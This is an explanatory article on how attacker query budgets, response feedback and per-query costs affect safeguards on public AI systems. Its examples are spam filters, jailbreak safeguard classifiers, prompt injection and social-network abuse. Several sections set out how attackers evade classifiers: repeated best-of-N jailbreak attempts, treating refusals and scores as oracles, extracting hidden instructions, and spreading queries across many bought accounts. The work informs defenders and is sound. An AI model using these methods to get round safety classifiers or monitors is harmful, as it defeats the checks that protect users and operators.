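# How attacker query budgets and feedback shape the security of publicly exposed AI systems

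## What an attacker spends and learns with each query

Publicly exposed AI systems take inputs from people their operators have never met. They include spam filters, chatbots, image checks on social networks, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to tell people from programs. Some users try to get past the safeguards on these systems. After a failed attempt, an attacker can usually change the input and try again, and the way the system rejected the last attempt may help in choosing the next. A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt can therefore still fail against a patient attacker. How soon it fails depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, how much each response reveals and how much each attempt costs.

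A *query* is any input sent to a publicly exposed AI system, such as a test email, a puzzle answer or a prompt. The *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker can send before money, time or access runs out. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper on stopping competitors from training their own models on a language model's answers, attributes this budget to the attacker's finances, the cost of running the model, the operator's quotas and monitoring, and the attacker's ability to get round those controls. The most familiar control is a *rate limit*, a cap on the queries that one account, address or payment method may send in a given time. An attacker may hold many accounts, however, and can then send more queries in total than the limit allows for one.

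*Feedback* is whatever the attacker learns from the system's response, including from a lack of response. An *oracle* is a system whose answers an attacker uses to test guesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the ability to send inputs and see results "query access". It describes attacks that need little else as the most practical, since the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. An *adaptive attacker* uses earlier responses to choose the next query. In the literature, "adaptive" can also describe an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, and the two often go together. A *static test* tries each input from a fixed set once, so it measures security against someone who neither retries nor learns.

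With language models, the safeguard is often a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, and it is *universal* if it works across many harmful questions. A *flagged query* is one that the defender's system marks as suspicious. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that flagging depends only on the classifier's output, so even a photo of a puppy can be flagged. That would be a *false positive*, a legitimate query or user that the system blocks.

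### Many tries at a small chance

Suppose each query has a probability p of getting through, and suppose the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 99 in 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 tries and 63% after 100. It passes 50% at the 69th try.

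An *attack success rate*, the share of attacker goals reached, means little unless the tester states the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the rate after one attempt as ASR@1 and the rate after N attempts as ASR@N. They argue that the usual tests, which allow one attempt or a handful, understate the risk from attackers who automate thousands of attempts.

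The formula can also overstate the risk because it treats every target as equally weak. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful question. If half of a system's targets never yield and the other half yield 2% of the time, the average success rate on a single try is 1%, the same as before, but no number of tries will get the attacker more than half the targets.

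| Tries per target | Every target yields 1% of the time | Half yield 2% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A one-try test cannot distinguish these systems, and even a ten-try test would need a large sample. Within a thousand tries, every attack on one system succeeds, compared with half of those on the other.

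Real systems look more like the right-hand column. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, using data from several commercial models and one open one. For each individual request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. On most of the models, the average over all requests fell much more slowly, because a minority of requests had only a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The exception was Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, where every request succeeded within the allotted attempts, so there were no such requests to slow the average. The same gap appears in attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success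 rates against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. If attempts were independent and all targets equally vulnerable, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%.

Feng and colleagues use this unevenness to predict how often attacks succeed as attempts increase. They assume that the chances of success vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. It follows that, for large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2.5. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 to within 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack does better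 can depend on the number of attempts. Of two published attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

One weakness of the forecast is that its Beta distribution implies every request will eventually succeed, even against a target that never yields. A hundred failures in a row are almost equally likely whether the true chance of success is zero or one in a million, so extending the curve far past measured budgets is unreliable.

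### What a response gives away

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed query, so it doesn't describe an adaptive attacker, who learns more or less from each failure depending on what the system returns.

Numerical scores give an attacker the most information. A filter that returns "94% likely to be spam" lets the sender see whether a small change helped, even when the message is still blocked. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, ranks attackers' access from most to least informative: scores for every category, scores for only the few most likely categories, the label alone, and no queries before the real attempt.

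Language models can explain their refusals, which is a kind of feedback that image classifiers don't provide. An explained refusal gives an attacker less information than scores do, but more than a bare refusal, because it also hints at the reason. Even the wording can reveal information. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a company assistant that sometimes declines to provide something and sometimes replies that it does not know, a difference that might reveal to the user whether the assistant has the information.

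The next level down is *one-bit feedback*, a response that reveals only whether the system blocked or allowed the query. Silence gives the attacker the least information, provided the attacker can't learn the outcome another way. If a blocked message vanishes but the sender can check another mailbox to see whether it arrived, the attacker still gets one-bit feedback, with a delay.

This order ranks feedback by how much information it gives, but attackers do not always manage to use that information. Suya and colleagues built an improved attack that received the score for the most likely category. It beat the earlier method for that setting but still did worse than an existing attack that received only the label.

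The value of a one-bit answer can depend on the question. Someone trying to find a number between one and a million by guessing blindly and crossing off each wrong guess needs about half a million guesses on average. Someone who can ask whether the number is higher or lower than a guess can halve the remaining range each time, so 20 answers are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

Both players receive one-bit answers. The blind guesser's first "no" was almost certain in advance and rules out only one number in a million, so that answer provides about 0.00002 of a bit of information. Each "higher" or "lower" provides close to a full bit. An operator who limits responses to yes or no therefore caps what each one can reveal, but the amount it actually reveals still depends on the question. The example shows the most that feedback can do. Safeguards seldom give answers as useful as "higher" or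 "lower", so attackers should not expect a reduction from half a million queries to 20.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure how the information a language model reveals affects the number of queries an attack needs. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 against three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extraction of a model's hidden instructions, and recovery of text the model was supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who saw only the answer's text needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's numerical scores for its words cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

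One proposed law says that an attacker willing to accept a failure chance of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the number of bits each response leaks about what the attacker wants to know. This is not a strict minimum in every case. A response that states a yes-or-no secret leaks one bit and settles the matter in one query, but for a failure chance of one in a thousand the formula gives about ten. The law works much better as a rule of thumb when each response leaks only a little information. In the experiments, doubling the leak roughly halved the queries needed on all seven models.

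Extra disclosure mainly helped adaptive attackers, who used each response to choose their next query. Attackers who worked through rewordings without looking at the responses needed far more queries, and extra disclosure helped them little or not at all. This is one reason a static test, which doesn't adapt to responses, can make a system look safe even when it reveals too much, such as numerical scores.

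*Response obfuscation* means that a defender deliberately withholds, coarsens, delays or falsifies a response so that an attacker learns less from it.

### What a query costs

An attacker's bill has three parts:

cost = development + (queries × price per query) + (accounts lost × price per account)

Development covers the work before and around the queries, such as acquiring expertise and software. An attacker does this work once and can reuse the results, which makes a universal jailbreak valuable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures this effort in hours. In the evaluation it proposes, hired testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each success takes. Because constant bans would leave the testers little time to find weaknesses, the developer instead tells them when it would have banned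 them and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates this penalty beforehand by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

Replacing closed accounts often costs an attacker far more than the queries themselves. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 queries at $0.001 each, for a total of $10. If the system flags half of them and closes an account after 20 flags, the attacker uses up 250 accounts. These cost $125 at $0.50 per account, or $5,000 at $20 per account. An attacker who stood to gain $1,000 would go ahead only at the lower account price, even though the classifier's accuracy and the price per query are the same in both cases.

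If each query has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a success takes 100 queries on average. At the same flagging rate, 50 of those are flagged, which uses up two and a half accounts. Each success therefore costs an average of about $1.35 with the cheap accounts and about $50 with the expensive ones, excluding development costs. The share of queries flagged matters just as much as the price of an account. If the system had flagged only one query in 20, the full run of 10,000 would have used up 25 accounts, and even the expensive ones would have cost only $500.

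Debenedetti and colleagues proposed comparing attacks by a weighted count of queries instead of the total their field had long used. Every query would add a small amount to the count, and each flagged query would add a much larger one, because a flag can lead to suspension or a ban, and replacement accounts cost money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives the example of the social network X, where an account may post up to 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after roughly 5 to 10 violations. If half of an attacker's posts break the rules, the account would reach that point after about 20 posts, far below the daily limit.

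Flags can also hurt an attacker in ways the formula does not fully capture, by bringing in block lists and human reviewers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of this research, argues that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender. Whether anyone notices depends on *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries or accounts instead of judging each interaction alone. Without it, a defender sees 250 accounts with 20 flags each as 250 separate small incidents.

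### What a defender can change

A defender can reduce how many attempts an attacker gets, reduce what each attempt reveals, or increase the money or effort each one takes. Vassilev and colleagues list measures of all three kinds for language models, including caps on total queries, less detailed outputs, bans and identity checks. They warn that restrictions on use may also limit beneficial uses.

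Each of these defenses also burdens legitimate users. A rate limit strict enough to hamper an attacker will also stop a business with a large, legitimate workload. Honest users who are refused without a reason can't tell what to change. An identity check that makes accounts expensive for attackers also requires everyone else to submit documents.

*Trident* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that counts the bits of influence and of feedback in each run and can cap both. Based on replays of recorded runs with both caps at 32 bits, it estimates that attack success with GPT-4.1 would fall from 4.1% to 3.1%, and the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. With other models, task completion would fall by 8 to 15 percentage points. The actual loss could be smaller, because an agent that could see its remaining budget might plan around it.

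The more an honest user queries the system, the more likely they are to lose their account by mistake. Suppose the classifier in the invented example wrongly flags 1% of honest queries. An honest user would then reach the 20-flag limit after about 2,000 queries, so someone who sends 100 a day would lose their account in under three weeks. The operator can let old flags expire to spare that user, but this also gives a larger query budget to any attacker willing to spread queries over time.

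## Test messages against email spam filters

A statistical spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch and add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold, but must know or guess which words those are.

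*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much test messages help attackers get spam past filters. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, which sets each word's weight separately. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the weights together to sort the training messages as accurately as it can. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that the filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, but some of it reflects users' inconsistent labelling, and filters set to 5% in a brief trial were easier to attack.

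Lowd and Meek then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker without feedback had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words helped, but it usually took more than a thousand. With the best lists the pair compiled from public text, it took 112 words against one filter and 149 against the other.

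An attacker with an account behind the filter could do better by sending test messages and seeing whether the filter marked each one as spam, which gives one bit of feedback per message. Lowd and Meek tried a short search for good words and a longer search for the best ones.

| Attacker | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
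| Short search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Long search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first few thousand queries produced most of the savings. Against the maximum entropy filter, the short search saved 129 words, or one word for every 33 queries. The long search used almost 65,000 more queries to save another 11 words, or nearly 5,900 queries per word.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes when not under attack, missing 31% less spam. It also did slightly better against an attacker who could only guess. But its weights were more extreme. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, and an attacker who could send queries was able to find such words. A static test would have favored the maximum entropy filter, even though nine words could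 beat it. Lowd and Meek also trained a version with smaller weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries as attacks on the original, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on how much spam the resulting word list gets through. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through. If a filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many. Finding the word list is upfront work, so the search is most worthwhile against a filter that many people share.

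### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a companion paper, studies the more general question of how many yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to find a message that passes the filter with close to the least possible damage to its content. Each change to the spammer's ideal sales pitch adds a penalty, such as one unit for every word added or disguised. If m is the lowest total penalty among messages the filter would allow, the attacker looks for a message that passes with a penalty of no more than k × m, for some chosen k. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable, meaning efficient to attack, if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which depends largely on how many features the filter uses.

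Their results cover linear filters, which add up weights as both Hotmail filters did. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε above zero. If each feature is either present or absent, as words are, they proved that the attacker can get within twice the lowest cost, provided that every change has the same cost. The attacker can find a low-cost message without working out the filter itself, which can be much harder. Even deciding whether one particular word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general solution is known.

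In simulations on the Hotmail data, more than half of the messages found needed at most 17% more word changes than the fewest possible, and none needed more than 50% more. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the median search took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, and the longest took about 6.5 million. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, while the median number of changes rose only from 23 to 34 for naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start, though a real attacker could probably have tried again with different messages.

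This method takes many more queries than the short search in the other paper, and it produces one disguised message instead of a reusable word list. Lowd and Meek designed it to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked messages, or whose allowed messages, form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear filters and detectors that allow anything close enough to normal and block the rest. If the attacker measures the change to a message as the weighted sum of the changes to each feature, they can find a nearly minimal change that evades the filter with a polynomial number of queries, although mapping the filter's whole boundary can take exponentially many. If the blocked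 set is convex and the attacker instead measures the change as straight-line distance, Nelson and colleagues proved that no efficient method exists for finding a nearly minimal change.

A polynomial number of queries can also be impractical. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, gives the best bounds known in 2010. If the blocked set is convex, the attacker needs on the order of L + √L × D queries, where D is the number of features and L is the number of times the search must halve its uncertainty. If the allowed set is convex, the best known method needs on the order of D⁵. With 1,000 features and nine halvings, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,000 queries for a convex blocked set and a million billion for a convex allowed set.

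The theory also leaves out much of what makes querying difficult in practice. It counts queries but ignores whether they are flagged and whether the attacker's account is closed. *Classifier Evasion* acknowledges that heavy querying arouses suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening more accounts or probing slowly, both of which take extra resources. The proofs assume that the filter doesn't change during the search and always gives the same answer to the same input. They also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of features, whereas a spammer has to write an actual email.

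Another assumption is that the attacker tests the same filter that protects the victims. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everyone because individual Hotmail users had labelled too few messages to train their own. The assumption fails when each filter is trained on one person's mail. The programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filtering, argued in 2002 that the words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are things like friends' names and terms from work. These differ for every recipient, and a spammer has no obvious way to learn them from a test account.

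### How spammers get an answer

A spammer can open a mailbox at a public webmail provider, send messages to it and see whether the filter blocks them. The spammer can't do this with a personal filter on somebody else's computer, and so needs a signal from that computer. One way to get it is to include an image stored on the spammer's server. If the recipient's mail program fetches the image when the message is opened, the spammer learns that the message got through. If the server receives no request for the image, the spammer can't tell whether the filter blocked the message or the recipient never opened it.

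*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes testing messages against POPFile, a personal spam filter. Without feedback, adding random words got only 0.04% of the spam delivered. With feedback from images, it was possible to find a small set of words that could get a spam through, but doing so took 10,000 messages to a single user. Graham-Cumming called this attack impractical.

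Mail programs can close this channel by not loading remote images. Bounce messages and error codes from the receiving server can also reveal whether the filter blocked a message, and Graham-Cumming wrote that blocking all such feedback defeats the attack "trivially". That seems right for a personal filter, but a public webmail provider cannot stop spammers from seeing what reaches their own mailboxes without also breaking the service for everyone else. An attacker who loses all feedback can still guess which words to add, though against the Hotmail filters that meant adding 112 or 149 words instead of a few dozen.

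Lowd and Meek also considered response obfuscation, such as having the filter sometimes give the wrong answer on purpose. They expected it only to slow the attacker. If a filter reverses one answer in ten at random, an attacker who sends each test message three times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time, at three times the number of queries. Meanwhile, the filter misplaces a tenth of everybody's mail. Making errors only on borderline messages would do less damage, but the attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message was near the threshold.

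### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence, because the filter soon stops treating words that spammers overuse as signs of legitimate email. In a preliminary test, they let the attacker add up to 100 words per message. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the short search and 87% less when they came from the long one. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less in both cases.

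They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, whose spam used the same kind of attack, and gave these messages extra weight. On a separate set of attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack, with a drop of 0.15% at worst.

The attackers in this test kept using their old word lists and did not query the retrained filters, so the test provides little evidence about adaptive attackers. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. If every retraining made the old list useless, a spammer facing weekly updates would have to send the 4,262 queries every week instead of once. That may be impractical for a small campaign but easy for a large one.

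Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. Graham-Cumming tested a filter that retrained automatically on its own decisions, and flooded it with junk messages designed to distort its word statistics. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. The attack was inefficient, requiring 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, and the operator could prevent it by discarding rare words or turning off automatic learning.

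An attack can instead make a filter block legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming reports a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter began to treat those words as signs of spam, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

### Charging senders in computing time

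Another approach, proposed by Dwork and Naor (1992) in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, discourages bulk email by requiring the sender's computer to do a moderately hard calculation for each message. The calculation might take the sender ten seconds to solve and the recipient a hundredth of a second to check. It depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender cannot reuse an old answer. At ten seconds each, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Recipients could exempt regular correspondents, and approved bulk senders could pay a fee to avoid the calculation.

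In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton estimated that the calculation would have to take about 43 seconds per message to deter spammers who bought their own computers. But many spammers hijack other people's computers, so the computing time costs them almost nothing. For this case, Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and set a target of one spam for every hundred legitimate emails. To meet it, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, which requires a calculation of 346 seconds per message.

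An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so sending them would take nearly six hours of computing. The busiest senders could not send all their mail, since one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed that 1.56% sent more than the scheme would allow. People also tend to send mail in bursts, while a hijacked computer can work around the clock. Spread evenly, the limit comes to about 11 messages an hour, and 13% of customers exceeded that.

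*On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor) had already addressed one source of unfairness, differences in processor speed, by basing the calculation on memory speed, which varies less between computers. This helps people with slow machines but doesn't stop spammers from using stolen ones.

Several respondents to Laurie and Clayton accepted that requiring the same amount of computation from every sender would hurt honest ones, and tried to apply the requirement more selectively. Adam Back, the developer of the hashcash scheme, said in 2004 that its current version used the computation to reduce false positives and did not require it of everyone. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring it only for mail that looked like spam.

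*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) tied the computation required to send a message to the sender's reputation. New senders and recent spammers would face a calculation of about 350 seconds, and senders with a good record one of 10 seconds. In the paper's simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and legitimate senders spent 52. The legitimate average far exceeded 10 seconds because the simulated filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages, and each flag triggered the longer calculation for the sender's next 14 messages.

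John Levine objected in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (2006) that spammers could look up which hijacked machines still had good reputations and send from those, which would make the reputation system an oracle. Liu and Camp's simulation partly answers this, because a filter that catches 99% of spam would usually ruin a machine's reputation at the first attempt. But a recipient with a filter that good has much less need for proof of work. Levine similarly asked "why bother?" if proof of work still needs all the usual filtering and limits. He also reported that Dwork had agreed hijacked machines made the original idea unusable. *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?*, a 2009 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, noted that its author had never seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton.

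### What large mail providers require now

Large providers now combine reputation with proof of who sent a message and extra rules for heavy senders. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to keep their reported spam rate below 0.3% and to authenticate their domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Senders can authenticate with SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send for the domain, or DKIM, which adds a digital signature.

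Anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts needs both SPF and DKIM authentication, as well as DMARC, a policy that tells receiving servers what to do when a message fails those checks. Google also requires one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail. Senders who ignore the guidelines risk having their sending limits lowered or their messages blocked or sent to spam.

Since May 2025, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* have required domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts to use all three forms of authentication. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Microsoft would reject noncompliant bulk mail from the first day, but Microsoft's announcement said that such mail would go to the junk folder at first and be rejected soon after. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines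 FAQ*, Gmail began stricter enforcement in November 2025, including temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that the requirements had not changed, and Satish M's *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (2026) described the same rules with heavier penalties a year later.

Authentication lets a provider link messages from the same domain and count complaints against them together, which is a form of batch-level monitoring. It doesn't show that a message is legitimate, since spammers can authenticate their own domains. But a spammer whose domain gets a bad reputation has to replace it, much as an attacker has to replace a closed account.

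Providers can also explain some rejections without revealing much about others. A sender whose message is rejected for missing authentication learns which published rule to follow, but nothing about how the filter judges the text. Gmail no longer shows senders a reputation score (Mailgun, *How to Troubleshoot Gmail Deliverability With No Reputation Score*, 2026). This removes a source of feedback for spammers, but also for honest companies trying to find out why their mail isn't arriving.

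These rules do little to stop a spammer from testing messages on a private mailbox, whose owner will never report them. A spammer could finish Lowd and Meek's short searches in a day without reaching the 5,000-message threshold, and their long ones in two weeks, although modern filters may require a very different number of messages. The rules matter more once the spammer writes to strangers, because a campaign of 10 million messages is well over the threshold and any recipient can report it.

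## Hidden and delayed responses at Facebook

An email provider cannot stop spammers from checking what arrives in mailboxes they opened themselves. A social network has more control because it decides what both the sender and the recipient see, so it can show a message to its sender and hide it from everyone else. Facebook was doing this by 2011, when three of its engineers, Stein, Chen and Mangla, described the site's defences in *Facebook Immune System*.

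Facebook's Immune System was software that looked for fake accounts, spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). It checked every action on the site, including reading. In March 2011 it made 25 billion checks a day, and 650,000 a second at peak. When a user was waiting for the result, the check had to take less than 50 milliseconds. The paper describes the system's design and the engineers' experience of running it, but it is not a controlled trial, so it can't show how much any one part of the design helped.

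### The four-phase cycle

Stein and colleagues describe the contest with attackers as a cycle.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook has not noticed the attack | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker |
| Defense | The response works, and the attacker has not noticed | Facebook |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Facebook |

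The attacker controls the Detect phase, despite its name, because the attack keeps working while Facebook trains a model or compiles a list of bad links. Facebook controls the Mutate phase because the attack stays blocked until the attacker finds a way around the block. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two until the attack is no longer profitable.

Hiding the response lengthens the Defense phase. A suspected phisher still sees their own phishing messages, but the intended victims don't. This is falsifying response obfuscation, since the messages appear to the attacker to have been allowed. An attacker who is deceived keeps wasting time and accounts on messages that reach nobody.

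To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook bases its detection on features that are hard for attackers to change. A slide in Stein's 2011 talk *Protecting the Graph* read, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" When phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, Facebook filtered the messages by their text, and the phishers disguised it. Facebook then looked at the internet addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to send through networks of hijacked computers and proxies, machines that relay other people's traffic.

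Unlike designers of ordinary classifiers, who choose features only for accuracy, Facebook also had to consider how hard each feature would be for an attacker to fake. The Hotmail filters showed a similar problem, since the more accurate of the two was easier to beat. How hard a feature is to fake depends on the attacker. Malicious software on a victim's computer sends from the victim's usual address, so the address doesn't help detect the attack. Facebook found reports from the victim's friends more useful against that kind of attack.

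### Acting early or acting accurately

The paper includes a timeline of one phishing attack, which began with a small set of accounts. Some recipients typed their passwords into a fake page, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in hour 8 and responded at once, and the volume fell as owners regained their accounts. In an attack like this, the query budget grows with each success, because the attacker gains another account to send from.

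That is why Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. In their example, a filter available today has a 2% false positive rate, and the attack has reached 1,000 users. Waiting until tomorrow would cut the rate to 1%, but by then the attack would have reached 100,000 users, so they would act today. If these rates apply to the affected users, acting today would produce 20 false positives, and waiting would produce 1,000.

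The argument is weaker if the filter also checks people the attack never reached, because their number doesn't grow with the attack. Suppose it screens 10 million legitimate messages on either day. The hurried version wrongly blocks 200,000 of them and the more careful one 100,000. Blocking 100,000 more legitimate messages may still be worth it to keep a phishing message away from 99,000 people, but the choice is much less clear.

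Facebook could measure such mistakes without waiting for complaints by withholding a response from a small group of users, called a holdout, and observing what happened. For example, if the classifier labelled a friend request as unwanted, Facebook could check whether the recipient rejected it. This shows how often the classifier is wrong, but it doesn't help people outside the holdout whom the classifier has wrongly blocked.

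### Late feedback, tested on Instagram

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) recommended minimizing feedback and delaying it as much as possible, which is similar to Facebook's practice. He warned against returning detailed error codes or confidence values, a precaution some language model operators also take. He also recommended limiting how often attackers can test a system.

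How much a delay helps depends on how many accounts the attacker has. The higher-or-lower search for a number between one and a million takes 20 answers, and each answer determines the next question, so an attacker with one account who gets one answer a day needs 20 days. An attacker with 999 accounts could ask 999 questions on the first day, narrow the range to a thousand numbers, and finish on the second day. That takes about a hundred times as many queries, so the delay forces the attacker to either wait longer or use many more queries.

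DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), from the University of California, San Diego and Facebook, ran the sort of experiment that the 2011 paper lacks. *Following Their Footsteps* studies services that sell followers and likes on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Customers give a service their password, and it uses their accounts to follow other people and like those people's photos. The team estimated that three of these businesses together took in more than $1 million a month.

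The team divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups and set a daily limit on suspicious activity. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram immediately blocked follows above the limit in one group. In a second group it let them through and removed them a day later, and a third group served as a control. The services reacted to blocking at once. They cut their follows to just under the limit and kept probing it, apparently automatically. They did not react to the delayed removals. A second experiment covered 90% of the services' customer accounts. It used delayed removal for about a week and then blocking for a week, and the services again reacted only to the blocking.

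Both measures ultimately left the same number of follows in place. Blocking also revealed which actions Instagram could recognise, acting as what DeKoven and colleagues call an "oracle".

Another possible reason the services ignored the delayed removals is that the removals did most of them little harm. These services relied on people following back when a stranger followed them. Instagram notified those people straight away, so many had a day to follow back before the original follow disappeared. The same services already offered to unfollow people afterwards, so that customers would keep only the followers they had gained. This doesn't explain why Hublaagram, which swapped follows among its own customers, didn't react either. But Hublaagram earned most of its money from likes, and may not have watched its follows closely.

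The later results were also mixed. For several more months, Instagram kept blocking likes and kept removing follows after a delay. Every service moved its likes to other networks where the block did not apply, one of them by using a large set of proxies. Another later moved its follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them. This supports delaying the response. Yet Hublaagram, the largest earner, could not keep its likes unblocked and eventually listed everything it sold as "out of stock". Attackers can learn from a visible block that they need to adapt, but they may not be able to afford to.

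### The price of another account

Bursztein called the widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. By 2011, Facebook had already seen attackers create fake accounts in parallel to get around the limits on each one. It tried to catch fake accounts before they earned back what they cost. Hijacked accounts were worth more to attackers because they came with real friends who trusted them.

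In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) measured the price of fake Twitter accounts by buying 121,027 of them from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Merchants filled 90% of orders within three days, and prices hardly changed. The team also recorded advertised prices for Facebook accounts but could not check whether those accounts worked.

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message to a working phone number, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. A University of Cambridge index tracks their price daily. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

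| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| Twitter account, 2012–13 | $0.04 (median); $0.01–0.20 (range) |
| Facebook account without phone verification, 2012–13 | $0.10 (advertised) |
| Facebook account with phone verification, 2012–13 | $0.45–1.50 (advertised) |
| Phone verification for Meta, 2024–25 | $0.08 (average) |
| Phone verification for X or Instagram, 2024–25 | $0.10 (average) |
| Phone verification for WhatsApp, 2024–25 | $1.02 (average) |

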